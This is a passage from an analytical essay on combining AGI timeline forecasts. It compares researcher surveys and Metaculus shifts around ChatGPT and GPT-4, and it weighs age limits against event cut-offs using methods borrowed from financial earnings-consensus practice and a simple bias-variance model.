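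A change in where respondents came from couldn't explain the 13-year shift in the HLMI date either. Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that people who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if the share of these respondents had gone from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only about 11 years.

These checks don't cover changes in who publishes at the two conferences. Each survey went to people who had recently published there, and the fast-growing field gains new authors every year, some of whom may have joined because language models impressed them. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% to 95%. Neither difference seems large enough to produce a 13-year shift on its own, but no published comparison follows the same people from 2022 to 2023.

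In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) make such a comparison for an earlier period. In 2019, they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. Among these 49 people, the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

The 2076 figure comes only from the 49, though it is easy to misreport as the view of AI researchers in 2019. A separate group of 289 researchers, whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time, gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample. The new group had an easier definition, under which machines have to outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the 2016 definition, which the 49 also had, requires every task. An easier definition ought to produce an earlier date, so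 researchers' forecasts may have moved later, as those of the 49 did, even though 2060 is close to 2058.

The 14-year shift among the 49 respondents was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. It was also as large as the shift people now credit to ChatGPT, even though neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT came out in between, so a small panel can produce a change of this size without a major event to cause it. The 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023 is based on far more answers. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and named a year for each, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 10,000 times.

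### How much depends on the analysis

AI Impacts asked half of the survey respondents for the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance of it arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves year by year to get a single forecast.

The wording of the question makes a big difference. In 2023, people asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Wording can't explain the shift since 2022, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that the two groups combined gave in 2022.

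Other choices also matter when comparing analyses. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. Fitting a more flexible curve that passes exactly through each person's answers made almost no difference to the aggregate. Taking the median of the curves instead of their mean narrowed the range of dates, but when HLMI and FAOL were analysed separately, it barely changed the year by which each reached a 50% probability.

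Combining HLMI and FAOL changed the result most. Adamczewski argues that the two questions ask about nearly the same thing, and that presenting them separately lets readers pick the one they prefer. Of the seven academic works he found that cited the survey and reported at least one of the two, six gave only HLMI, which has the earlier date. He gave both questions equal weight and put the 50% year at 2073.

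Adamczewski's analysis shows how easily a change of method can be mistaken for a change of opinion. A reader who compared the published 2022 figure for HLMI, 2060, with his figure of 2073 from the 2023 survey would conclude that researchers' forecasts had moved 13 years later after ChatGPT. Method makes a smaller difference to the 2016 forecast, where the same answers give 2061 under AI Impacts' method and 2058 under the one Zhang and colleagues used. Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 survey, so his work doesn't show how far a combined forecast would have moved since 2022.

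Researchers also disagreed widely. Among the 2023 respondents who named years, the middle 70% put an even chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. Many researchers in 2022 would have given dates well before the 2023 average, so the fact that a forecast predates ChatGPT is little guide to whether it is early or late.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 can account for

The surveys can't show that ChatGPT in particular caused the 13-year change in the HLMI date. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude all came out between the two surveys. In the same period, two open letters about AI risk were widely publicised and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these could have influenced someone who had rarely thought about AGI before. 80,000 Hours nonetheless treats ChatGPT as the cause of many shorter forecasts, and reads the change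 as a sign that researchers were as surprised as everyone else by ChatGPT's success.

The open letters are the easiest rival explanation to test, at least roughly. If alarm about AI had driven the answers, respondents should have become more worried as well as giving earlier dates. Instead, the share who put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. The mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. These results count against the idea that researchers simply absorbed the letters' message, though public discussion may still have persuaded them that AGI was closer without making them more pessimistic.

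Using the systems may have changed forecasts more than hearing about them did. An anonymous commenter under Leong's 2023 post argued that most people hadn't seen GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 coming because news about AI had sounded like promotion for crypto scams until they could try a model themselves. This would explain why AI researchers barely reacted to the papers of spring 2022 but gave much earlier dates a year later. It also fits Samotsvety's remark about time spent with the latest systems. But nobody has tested the idea on the survey data, and the researchers also had more than a year of other news to react to.

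On Metaculus, where the readings are closer together in time, little of the movement can be due to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. The median forecast for weak AGI fell by 21 years between October 2021 and spring 2023, and about 18 years of that drop had happened by July 2022. The small change around ChatGPT's release may partly be a continuation of the summer's decline.

GPT-4 is a more likely cause, because the strong median fell by six or seven years between early 2023 and that spring, but other causes are hard to rule out. On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The table's first reading after GPT-4 is from two days later, 24 March. New forecasters were also still joining.

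The evidence suggests that different groups changed their forecasts at different times. For Metaculus forecasters, it best supports a shift in response to the cluster of AI releases in spring 2022, with a smaller one around GPT-4. For AI researchers, it places the shift between August 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT came out in that period, but the surveys would look the same if most respondents had changed their minds in March 2023 or later.

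## Choosing between an age limit and an event cut-off

An age limit is the simplest calendar-based rule, and an event cut-off is the simplest event-based one. Both draw a line in time and drop whatever falls before it. Suppose someone calculates an aggregate on date T, and one of the forecasts has information date d:

- An age limit of length L keeps the forecast if T − d is at most L.
- An event cut-off at date E keeps the forecast if d is later than E.

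An age limit's cut-off date moves forward every day, while a cut-off at GPT-4's release stays at 14 March 2023 until the person in charge of the pool names another event. The definition above counts answers given on the day of a release as coming before it, because the respondent may not have heard about it yet.

### Steady news and sudden news

An age limit makes sense if news arrives steadily, because a forecast's age is then a good measure of how much its author has missed. If news instead arrives in jumps with little in between, an event cut-off makes sense, because a forecast made the day after the last jump is about as good as one made yesterday, even if that jump was three years ago.

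Forecasts in the surveys of AI researchers seem to have changed more in jumps, since their HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by thirteen between 2022 and 2023. A 12-month limit would have worked badly in both periods. It would have discarded the 2016 answers in 2017, although researchers still gave almost the same date in 2022. It would then have kept the 2022 answers until August 2023, months after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

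But forecasters sometimes change their minds for reasons that aren't tied to a dated event. Samotsvety's members attributed part of their change in views in January 2023 to having spent more time on the arguments. An age limit at least allows for this kind of change, which an event cut-off can't account for.

### How financial data companies do it

Stock analysts forecast each company's earnings per share, and data companies combine these estimates into a "consensus", usually a mean or median. When a company announces bad news, some analysts revise within hours and others take weeks, so the consensus mixes estimates that reflect the news with older ones that don't. Data companies have written rules for handling this mixture.

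Some data providers use only an age limit. FactSet's consensus is usually the median of the estimates from the last 100 days, according to Infront Analytics' *Number of Estimates*.

The SmartEstimate uses both kinds of rule. It comes from StarMine, a company that now belongs to LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, and it was still in use in August 2026, when Dhillon (2026), in *S&P 500 Earnings Insight*, relied on it to look for likely earnings surprises. Dhillon (2020), in *Benefiting from the SmartEstimate during times of uncertainty*, sets out the procedure:

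1. Drop every estimate more than 120 days old.
2. If a majority of analysts have revised within a short time, drop the estimates of those who didn't. Each of them stays out until they submit a new estimate.
3. Take a weighted average of the rest, with more weight on recent estimates and on analysts with good records.

The second step is an event cut-off that doesn't require anyone to name the event. StarMine looks only for a revision cluster, which it takes as a sign that something important has happened.

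Dhillon (2022), in *Product Insights*, gives the example of the delivery company FedEx, which reported a sharp slowdown in global demand on 15 September 2022 and withdrew its guidance for the quarter. Analysts updated all but four of the 24 estimates within 48 hours, and StarMine removed the other four. The SmartEstimate was then $2.89 per share, compared with $3.35 for the plain mean. If an analyst had published an estimate on 14 September and not updated it, StarMine would have removed it when it was only days old, which no sensible age limit could have done.

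The 46-cent gap overstates the cluster rule's effect, because the SmartEstimate also gives more weight to the more accurate analysts. Dhillon doesn't separate the two effects.

The detection rule is only partly specified. Dhillon doesn't give the length of the "short time window" or any share more exact than a majority, though the FedEx case shows that 48 hours is short enough. Dhillon's two explanations make it clear that StarMine removes the estimates of analysts who hadn't revised. LSEG's *StarMine SmartEstimates* lists "stale, clustered and outlier estimates" as excluded, which, if taken literally, would also remove the estimates of analysts who had revised.

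LSEG also sells data on the clusters themselves. Its *IBES Smartestimates & Analytics* lists a date for each cluster and a separate detection date. Someone testing a cluster rule on old forecasts should use the detection date, because nobody could have acted on the cluster before then.

O'Reilly's *News Flow and Analyst Revisions*, a chapter from a handbook on news and finance, follows Bagnoli, Levine and Watts in using a more exact definition, which counts a cluster when at least three different analysts revise their forecasts for the same company within three trading days. A fixed number like this doesn't transfer well to AGI forecasts. Three people will hardly ever revise within the same three days in a survey panel that answers once a year, but it may happen every week on a Metaculus question with several hundred forecasters. A cluster rule for a platform has to compare the number of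 revisions with the normal number for that question.

### Named events and the analysts who saw them coming

Refinitiv, a data company now owned by LSEG, has a second method for its ordinary consensus, and this one does start from named kinds of event. Stockopedia's *About our estimates data* lists profit warnings, improved company guidance, unexpected results, and mergers or acquisitions. Refinitiv excludes the old estimates once analysts start to revise after one of these events, whereas StarMine waits for a majority. Refinitiv also reviews every estimate older than 100 days.

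The method exempts analysts who had already allowed for the event in their estimates. That is reasonable for company earnings. If a company warns that profits will be 20% lower, and an analyst had already published a figure about 20% below everyone else's, the old estimate already reflects the warning.

The exemption is much harder to apply to AGI forecasts. In the invented pool, P4 answered 2046 in October 2022, close to the 2044 that P8 gave a year later. P4 might have foreseen something like ChatGPT, or might have chosen 2046 for a completely different reason. Keeping P4 and dropping P1 would give a mean of 2040.7, but the only reason to treat them differently would be that P4's answer is closer to the new ones. Applying the exemption that way will make the old forecasts appear to agree with the new ones. A written explanation from before the event would be better evidence. If P4 had written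 in October 2022 that a popular chatbot was likely within months, there would be a case for keeping the forecast.

A simpler remedy is to ask forecasters whether they still hold their old forecasts. In 1998, I/B/E/S, the database behind these products, already recorded a "review date" as well as the date of each estimate. The review date was the most recent date on which someone had confirmed the estimate as accurate. The database also recorded when analysts withdrew estimates. Together these fields distinguish analysts who still hold an old view from those who have stopped covering the company. If P1 had confirmed on 1 October 2023 that they still expected AGI in 2060, their information date would become 1 October 2023 and the forecast would pass a ChatGPT cut-off. The mean would then be 2042.7 instead of 2039.8, so one confirmation could change the mean more than the choice between ChatGPT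 and GPT-4 as the cut-off.

### Whether newer forecasts are more accurate

LSEG's own accuracy figures give little evidence about either exclusion rule. Dhillon (2021), in *20 years of StarMine SmartEstimates, 20 years of outperformance*, reports that when the SmartEstimate differs from the mean by more than 2%, it correctly predicts whether earnings will be above or below expectations about 70% of the time. That figure is for the whole method, including the weighting by past accuracy. It also needs to be compared with how often companies beat expectations anyway. Dhillon counted 85% of reporting companies beating expectations in the summer of 2026, one of the highest rates on record, so guessing "above" every time that season would have been right more than 70% of the time.

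Academic work gives more independent support for preferring recent forecasts. Kim, Lobo and Song describe it as well established that analysts' more recent forecasts are more accurate than those made earlier in the period, and cite a 1988 study by O'Brien. This is partly because the recent forecasts are made closer to the result. An analyst who forecasts a quarter's earnings in its last week already has information from most of the quarter, whereas someone predicting that AGI will arrive in 2040 gains little by waiting three months.

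In *Accuracy, usefulness and the evaluation of analysts' forecasts*, Mozes (2003) measured how quickly analysts responded to a significant change in public information and found that the faster ones were less accurate. Mozes was a consultant to StarMine when it developed the SmartEstimate, but his finding doesn't favor the newest estimates. It suggests that forecasts from the first days after a release deserve some caution, even though they pass any event cut-off.

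None of this shows that dropping the older forecasts improves an average, because an average also gains from having more people in it.

### Deciding that an event counts

The person compiling a pool can decide in advance which events will count, look for clusters of revisions, or test a series of forecasts for a break.

A list of events fixed in advance is the hardest to manipulate afterwards. Earnings forecasters can make such a list easily because companies report on a known schedule. *Security analyst estimates performance viewing system and method*, Gatto's patent for StarMine's software, includes an option to exclude estimates according to how long before or after the company's last earnings report the analyst made them. AI has no such schedule, so a list would have to describe kinds of event, for example "the first public release of a new generation of model from one of these four companies".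 That description, written in 2021, would have covered GPT-4. It would probably have missed ChatGPT, which ran on a model from an existing series, and certainly Chinchilla, which was a research result about training.

Revision clusters avoid this problem and closely fit the definition of a capability shock, because that definition depends on what forecasters do. But they can only be found if forecasters revise. In the invented pool, P1 to P5 had all answered before GPT-4's release, and only P2 and P3 revised after it, two months apart. Neither StarMine's majority rule nor the rule of three analysts in three days would have detected anything, although the two forecasts moved by 12 and 10 years. A cluster also shows when forecasts moved, but not why. As O'Reilly puts it, "We only observe the actions of analysts" and not their motives.

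Evidence from finance suggests that recent news is a poor way to fill that gap. *Do Analyst Stock Recommendations Piggyback on Recent Corporate News?* (2015) found that only 27.9% of changes in analysts' buy and sell recommendations pointed in the same direction as the company's recent news. Recommendations aren't earnings forecasts, but crediting each change to the latest headline would usually have been wrong.

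A break test asks whether a series fits two separate patterns, one before a date and one after, much better than it fits a single pattern throughout. The usual version for a known date is the Chow test. Fit one line to all n readings and add up the squared errors to get S. Then fit one line to the readings before the date and another to those after it, and call the sums of squared errors S₁ and S₂. If each line has k coefficients (two for a straight line), the test statistic is

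F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)].

A large F means that splitting the series reduced the errors by more than chance would normally explain. If the date of the break is unknown, the analyst can calculate F for every plausible date and take the largest. The largest of many results will often be large by chance, so the analyst must then require a higher value. The commenters who argued over whether the strong Metaculus median turned in December 2021 or the following spring were looking for a break by eye, without that correction.

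AGI forecasts rarely provide enough data to test for a break. ESPAI has three waves, so with a straight line on each side, n − 2k is −1 and the test can't be run. A platform median has many more readings, but each day's median comes mostly from the same people as the day before, so the readings aren't independent and the ordinary test will find too many breaks.

Economists sometimes split a series where most people agree that something changed, without searching for the split point. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* does this with forecasts of US inflation, separating the high inflation of the 1970s from the calmer decades that followed. This works for describing the past but is less useful to someone who has to decide within weeks of a release.

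Another approach is to identify events from data other than the forecasts. Jiang and Kim (2010), in *Evaluating Analysts' Value*, used sudden jumps in share prices to mark important corporate events, then examined how analysts behaved around them. Analysts changed their recommendations more often on those days, but only 10% of the changes coincided with a jump. Benchmark scores are the obvious substitute for share prices in AI, but a poor one, because share prices jump when investors are surprised, while a benchmark score can jump even when everyone expected it to.

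### Checking with dummy dates

Any method is also worth running on dates when nothing notable happened. If forecasts moved by ten years around the chosen release and by no more than two around each of 20 of these dates, the release stands out. If they also moved by ten years around five of these dates, a shift of that size is not unusual for that series.

The Metaculus readings allow a rough comparison. Between 31 October and 9 December 2022, a period that includes ChatGPT's release, the median forecast for weak AGI moved from some point in 2028 to October 2027, which is three to 14 months earlier. Between 3 July and 31 October 2022, when none of the releases discussed earlier came out, it moved from March 2029 to some point in 2028, also three to 14 months earlier. The earlier period was about three times as long, so forecasts may have been moving faster around ChatGPT's release, but the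 size of the change alone would not have singled out that release.

GPT-3's release is also a poor cut-off. The 18-year fall in the same median around that release isn't decisive, because the median rose 15 years between the readings on either side of a dummy date in early 2021.

### How event cut-offs go wrong

The most common mistake is probably choosing the event with hindsight. The person who checked Metaculus nine days after ChatGPT's launch thought it had made little difference, but anyone looking back from late 2023 would think of ChatGPT first, because it had become the best-known AI product in the world. A compiler who sees the results before choosing among spring 2022, ChatGPT and GPT-4 can pick the cut-off that gives a preferred answer. On 1 November 2023, the mean of the invented pool is 2043.1, 2039.8 or 2039.4 under those three cut-offs, respectively. The compiler can prevent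 this by writing down the event before calculating anything or, when it's too late for that, can publish all three results.

A subtler mistake is to count only events that moved forecasts in the expected direction. Refinitiv's list includes both profit warnings and improved guidance, so it can remove estimates that are too high or too low. A list of AI releases works in only one direction, because a release can show that AI is further along than people thought, but slow progress seldom produces an event to list. The weak median moved from 2032 to 2047 between August 2020 and October 2021, and one forecaster wondered whether this was because no GPT-4 had appeared. No list of releases would have marked the August 2020 forecasts as out of date. Over several years, a rule like this will repeatedly remove old forecasts that predicted late dates and keep old ones that predicted early dates.

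Compilers can reduce the bias by including disappointments that have a date, such as a cancelled model, a failed replication, or a missed deadline for a promised system. An age limit also helps because it removes old forecasts whichever way opinion has moved.

When several releases come close together, moving the cut-off each time would leave hardly any forecasts, so it's usually better to treat them as one event with a first and a last day. Forecasts from before the first day are pre-shock, those from after the last day are post-shock, and the few in between can go in both calculations. If the event runs from ChatGPT's release to GPT-4's, P5 is the only forecaster in between. The mean is 2039.8 with P5 and 2039.4 without, so in this pool there's no need to settle which release mattered more.

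Forecasters' slowness to revise their views is harder to fix, because an event cut-off treats a forecast made the day after a release as fully informed, but people may need months to work out what the release means.

Economic forecasts made after natural disasters are a useful comparison because disasters are hard to foresee and have clear dates. Martinez (2025) estimated that the total effect of a shock the size of Hurricane Katrina on business economists' forecasts of US growth was more than double the immediate effect. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) reports that expectations react too little to economic shocks at first and overshoot later.

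P2, for example, revised a forecast from 2055 to 2043 on 1 April 2023, 18 days after GPT-4's release. If Martinez's ratio applied, and there is no evidence that it does, those 12 years would be less than half of the eventual change, and P2 would eventually give a date before 2031. If that revision had overshot, the date would then move back again. An event cut-off would count P2's forecast as up to date at every stage. The practical response is to wait a month or two before relying on post-shock answers, and to ask the earliest respondents again.

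A forecaster's silence after a release is harder to interpret. StarMine treats it as a sign that an estimate is out of date, which is reasonable for analysts whose job is to publish regularly. But someone who answered a single survey about AGI isn't expected to update their forecast, so their silence after GPT-4 may mean only that nobody asked them again.

### The rules applied to the pool

The table applies six rules to the invented pool on two dates. On 1 April 2023, 18 days after GPT-4's release, only P1 to P5 had answered, and P2 had revised that day.

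| Rule | Kept on 1 April 2023 | Mean | Kept on 1 November 2023 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | All five | 2048.2 | All eight | 2043.1 |
| 120-day limit | P2, P5 | 2042.5 | P7, P8 | 2039 |
| 12-month limit | All five | 2048.2 | All but P1, P4 | 2039.8 |
| 18-month limit | All five | 2048.2 | All eight | 2043.1 |
| ChatGPT cut-off | P2, P5 | 2042.5 | All but P1, P4 | 2039.8 |
| GPT-4 cut-off | P2 | 2043 | All but P1, P4, P5 | 2039.4 |

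On 1 November 2023, the 12-month limit and the ChatGPT cut-off keep the same six people, but only because nobody in the pool answered between 1 November 2022 and ChatGPT's release. In April, the 12-month limit drops nobody, so the mean is almost six years later than with the ChatGPT cut-off. An age limit works worst just after a major release, when nearly all the forecasts are recent but already out of date.

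The event cut-off has the opposite problem in April. Excluding forecasts made before GPT-4's release leaves only P2's, so the "aggregate" is one person's opinion. The 120-day limit leaves two people's forecasts on either date. A limit of that length suits company earnings, which analysts forecast every quarter, but people who forecast AGI may give a new forecast once a year or less.

Most of the difference between the November results comes from P1. Dropping P1 alone lowers the mean from 2043.1 to 2040.7, which is 2.4 of the 3.3 years between no rule and the ChatGPT cut-off. A small change in the age limit can therefore matter a lot. P1's forecast was 17 months old, so shortening the limit from 17 months to 16 would exclude it and lower the mean by 2.4 years. With the 18-month limit, the mean would fall by the same amount during December 2023, when P1's forecast passed that age, even if there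 were no news and nobody changed their mind.

The median is steadier. It is 2042.5 with no rule, 2041 with the ChatGPT cut-off and 2040 with the GPT-4 cut-off.

### When to combine the rules

An event cut-off does not remove forecasts as they age. If nobody in the pool answered again, then in 2030 the GPT-4 cut-off would still give 2039.4, based on five forecasts more than six years old. A pool intended to be maintained for years therefore also needs an age limit, but the limit can be long because the event cut-off already excludes forecasts made before sudden changes.

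The right age limit depends on how often people answer. The 2022 ESPAI closed on 3 August 2022 and the next one opened in October 2023. With a 12-month limit, the pool would have had no current answers from AI researchers for two months before the new survey opened. With a 120-day limit, the gap would have lasted ten months. For forecasts of AGI, a limit of 18 to 24 months seems sensible, though no one has established it from data.

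The compiler also has to say how the rules combine. StarMine drops an estimate if it fails either test. A more lenient version drops a forecast only if it is both too old and made before the event. With a 12-month limit and a GPT-4 cut-off, the choice hardly matters in November, when the strict version gives 2039.4 and the lenient one 2039.8. It matters a great deal in April, when the strict version keeps only P2 and gives 2043, while the lenient one keeps everyone and gives 2048.2. Neither April result is a good answer, because too few people had responded to GPT-4 by then.

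StarMine's cluster rule protects against this by taking effect only after a majority of analysts have revised, so it always keeps a majority of them. A cut-off at a named event has no such condition, but the compiler can add one by waiting until more than half of the people in the pool have answered since the event. On 1 April 2023, one of the five people in the invented pool had answered since GPT-4's release, and by the end of June three of six had. The cut-off would take effect on 1 October, when the answers from P7 and P8 brought the count to five of eight.

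Three of those five are newcomers, so this test is looser than StarMine's, which counts only revisions. If only revisions counted here, the cut-off would never apply, because just two of the five people who answered before GPT-4 answered again. A compiler in that position can use the age limit instead and contact the three who did not.

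## Excluding forecasts made before the event

The simplest option is to leave out forecasts that fail a staleness rule. Whether this makes the aggregate more accurate depends largely on whether the newer forecasts come from the same people.

### When the same person has answered again

Suppose that in August 2022 P2 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. P2 also saw a 50% chance of a striking AI release in the next year, and expected to raise the AGI estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 10% if it didn't. The 20% is the average of those two possible later estimates. Under the law of iterated expectations, a coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

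If the release happens, P2 raises the forecast to 30%. Averaging that with the earlier 20% would give 25%, which is partly a forecast for a world where the release never happened. The earlier forecast adds no information, because P2 already used everything behind it to reach 30%.

The law applies to probabilities and means, and medians don't average in the same way. But an old median year is still redundant if the new one takes account of everything the old one was based on. The invented pool therefore uses only each person's latest answer. Using all ten answers would move the mean from 2043.1 to 2045 and count P2 and P3 twice.

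Real forecasters aren't always coherent. If someone answers off the cuff each time, the old and new answers both contain random error, and averaging them cancels part of it. If someone reacts too slowly to news, the old answer shows which way they have been moving, and the best estimate lies further in that direction than the new answer. In either case, the two answers together should still count as only one person's forecast.

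### When different people made the old forecasts

P1 and P4 never gave another forecast. The six newer forecasters have seen ChatGPT, but they don't know everything that P1 and P4 knew. For example, P4 might run a robotics laboratory and have doubts about AGI that a chatbot's abilities would not resolve.

Hadshar quotes an XPT team in which some members extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. ChatGPT's release added evidence for the first group's view, but it didn't change the record of failed predictions.

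Keeping old forecasts like these adds forecasters, so more of their random errors cancel out, but it also pulls the aggregate towards out-of-date views. A simple model shows when keeping them makes the aggregate more accurate.

Suppose an aggregate gives equal weight to n new forecasts and m old ones. Each new forecast equals the true arrival year plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The old forecasts have random errors of the same size but are also b years too late on average. All the errors are independent.

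The mean of the new forecasts alone has an expected squared error of

s² / n.

In the mean of all the forecasts, the random part falls to s² / (n + m), but the old forecasts make the result bm / (n + m) years too late. The expected squared error is therefore

s² / (n + m) + [bm / (n + m)]².

Keeping the old forecasts helps if this is less than s² / n. Moving the random part to the other side gives

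[bm / (n + m)]² < s²m / [n(n + m)],

which simplifies to

b < s × √(1/n + 1/m).

The right-hand side is the break-even bias. The table gives it for a spread of s = 10 years.

| New forecasts | Old forecasts | Break-even bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.2 years |
| 5 | 5 | 6.3 years |
| 50 | 50 | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.5 years |

With five forecasts from before the event and five from after it, averaging only the newer ones gives a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of 4.5 years. Including the older ones reduces this to 3.2 years if they are unbiased, but raises it to 6.8 years if they predict dates 12 years too late on average.

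In the invented pool, a ChatGPT cut-off on 1 November 2023 keeps six forecasts and drops two, P1 and P4. The six have a standard deviation of about 4 years, so the break-even bias is 3.3 years. P2 and P3 revised their forecasts by 12 and 10 years. If P1 and P4 are out of date by a similar amount, the aggregate is better without them, even if the standard deviation were 10 years.

The break-even bias is also the standard error of the gap between the two groups' means, which is roughly the gap to expect from chance alone. Two groups of five could easily differ by six years by chance. When the bias is near the break-even point, the compiler can't tell from the pool whether to keep the old forecasts and needs other evidence, ideally from people who answered both before and after the event.

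### When forecasters share the same errors

The half-year figure for the large pool depends heavily on the forecasters' errors being independent, but forecasters often read the same news and arguments. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.1, the mean of 1,000 forecasts is only about as precise as the mean of ten independent ones.

The value of the old forecasts depends on who made them. If the old group's shared errors are unrelated to the new group's, the errors partly cancel, and the break-even bias for 1,000 new and 700 old forecasts rises from half a year to more than five years. It stays at about half a year if both groups share the same error, because the old forecasts can't correct it.

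Old forecasts are therefore most worth keeping when they come from a different kind of forecaster than the newer ones. There is less reason to keep the 2022 ESPAI once the 2023 results are available, because both waves surveyed researchers who publish at the same conferences and probably share many blind spots. The XPT superforecasters' predictions are more worth keeping, since their background differed from that of most people who have forecast AGI since.

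### If the new forecasters overreacted

The model assumes that the new forecasts are right on average. Suppose instead that AGI will arrive in 2045, and that excitement about a release has led the new forecasters to say 2041 on average, while the old forecasts averaged 2053, eight years too late. With five forecasts in each group and a spread of 10 years, the old ones should be dropped according to the formula, because eight is more than 6.3. But the typical error is 6 years for the new forecasts alone and 3.7 years for all ten, because the two groups are wrong in opposite directions.

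Anyone looking at this pool would see only the 12-year gap between the groups, which makes the old forecasts look even worse than they are. If the groups are large and equal in size, keeping the old forecasts helps as long as they are late by less than three times as much as the new ones are early.

Nobody can measure any overreaction before AGI arrives, but later changes in forecasts can give a hint. 80,000 Hours reports that over the year to February 2026, Metaculus forecasters added two years to the dates by which they gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving. They may have been correcting an overreaction or responding to disappointing news. Either way, anyone who drops a forecast because most people later changed their minds assumes that those people were right to do so.

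### What economists found about data from before a break

Economists have a similar problem with structural breaks, which are sudden changes in a relationship in their data. The standard advice is to estimate the relationship using only data from after the break. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006; final version in the *Journal of Econometrics*, 2007), Pesaran and Timmermann showed that including some of the earlier data can be better.

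Their argument is also about trading bias against random error. They studied regression models, which predict the next value in a series from other variables, and proved under simplifying assumptions that the best share of older data is larger when:

- the break is small
- there are few observations since the break
- the data are noisier after the break than before it

They then ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break, using series of 100 or 200 observations with the break a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They compared each method's mean squared error with the error from using all the data.

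Dropping the older data roughly halved the forecast error when one of the model's coefficients doubled halfway through a series of 100 observations. After a smaller change three quarters of the way through, dropping everything before the estimated break date reduced the error by 14%. Averaging forecasts based on data starting at many different dates, most of them before the break, reduced it by 21%. When only the noise increased at that point, dropping the older data raised the error by about 20%.

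These results support keeping old data less strongly than the theory does. When the true date of the break was known, using only the newer data was best or tied for best in every simulation of a single change in the coefficients. Much of the benefit of the older data came from not having to guess that date. The simulations also had at least 25 observations after the break, so they didn't cover pools of five or six, where the theory favours old data most.

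An AI release has an exact date, but the change in opinion often doesn't, and opinion changed at different times among Metaculus forecasters and AI researchers. A compiler who uses ChatGPT's release as the cutoff for both groups is therefore closer to an economist who has to estimate the date of a change than to one who knows it.

Pesaran and Timmermann add that a series with several breaks may return to an earlier level, making the oldest data more useful than some of the newer data. This happened on Metaculus, where the median forecast for weak AGI was 2032 in August 2020 and had returned to that year on 19 April 2022. Someone who had discarded the 2020 forecasts would have lost those that best matched opinion in April 2022.

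Choosing how much old data to keep is a difficult problem without a fully satisfactory solution, according to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024). The paper cites the financial crisis, when forecasters used such short periods of data that they left out earlier turbulence. One option is to drop old data only if including it would change the estimate by more than a set amount. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations from before a break and 250 from after it. Using all 500 moves the estimate halfway back to the old mean, and the method drops the older half only if the square of that movement is above a set threshold.

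### How 80,000 Hours treats the XPT superforecasters

80,000 Hours says the XPT superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, though its summary table lists 2047. The tournament asked for the years by which the chance would reach 5%, 50% and 95%, so the 25% year is presumably an interpolation.

The review gives four reasons to discount this forecast:

- It dates from before ChatGPT.
- The superforecasters lacked expertise in AI.
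- Some of their predictions about the growth of computing used in training had already proved wrong.
- Skill at forecasting political and economic events in the near term may not carry over to a radically new technology.

Only the date is a reason to treat the forecast as stale, because the other three points would apply equally if the superforecasters had made it recently.

The complaint about the computing forecasts is well founded. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the amount of computing a dollar buys was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was also wrong.

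XPT participants knew about much of the progress in 2022, which weakens the complaint about the date. One team quoted by Hadshar cited GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, as well as Cotra's move to an earlier date and a 15-year drop in a Metaculus forecast. The superforecasters might still have changed their minds after using ChatGPT, but they hadn't missed the developments that moved the Metaculus forecast that spring.

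80,000 Hours still gives the superforecasters some weight, but its table shows the effect of excluding them. The years for a 25% chance of AGI are 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for AI researchers and 2047 for the superforecasters. Excluding the superforecasters would move the mean year from 2032.2 to 2028.5, but the median only from 2029 to 2028. Neither average is a good forecast because the groups used different definitions, but the comparison shows how much one old forecast can shift the mean.

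### Whether the rule is selective

Critics of early AGI forecasts object that this kind of reasoning is selective: people who expect AGI soon accept the forecasts that agree with them and find reasons to reject the rest. One way to test this is to apply the ChatGPT cut-off to everyone. It would remove all of these forecasts:

| Forecast | Information date | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
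| Metaculus, strong question | 31 October 2022 | 2040 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | 2040 |
| XPT experts | 31 October 2022 | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022, HLMI | 3 August 2022 | 2060 |

Four of the six dates are earlier than 2047, the HLMI date that AI researchers gave in October 2023, so the cut-off removes early dates as well as late ones. Quoting Cotra's 2040 while dismissing the superforecasters' 2060 because of its age would be selective. 80,000 Hours doesn't do this, since all its other forecasts are from 2023 or later.

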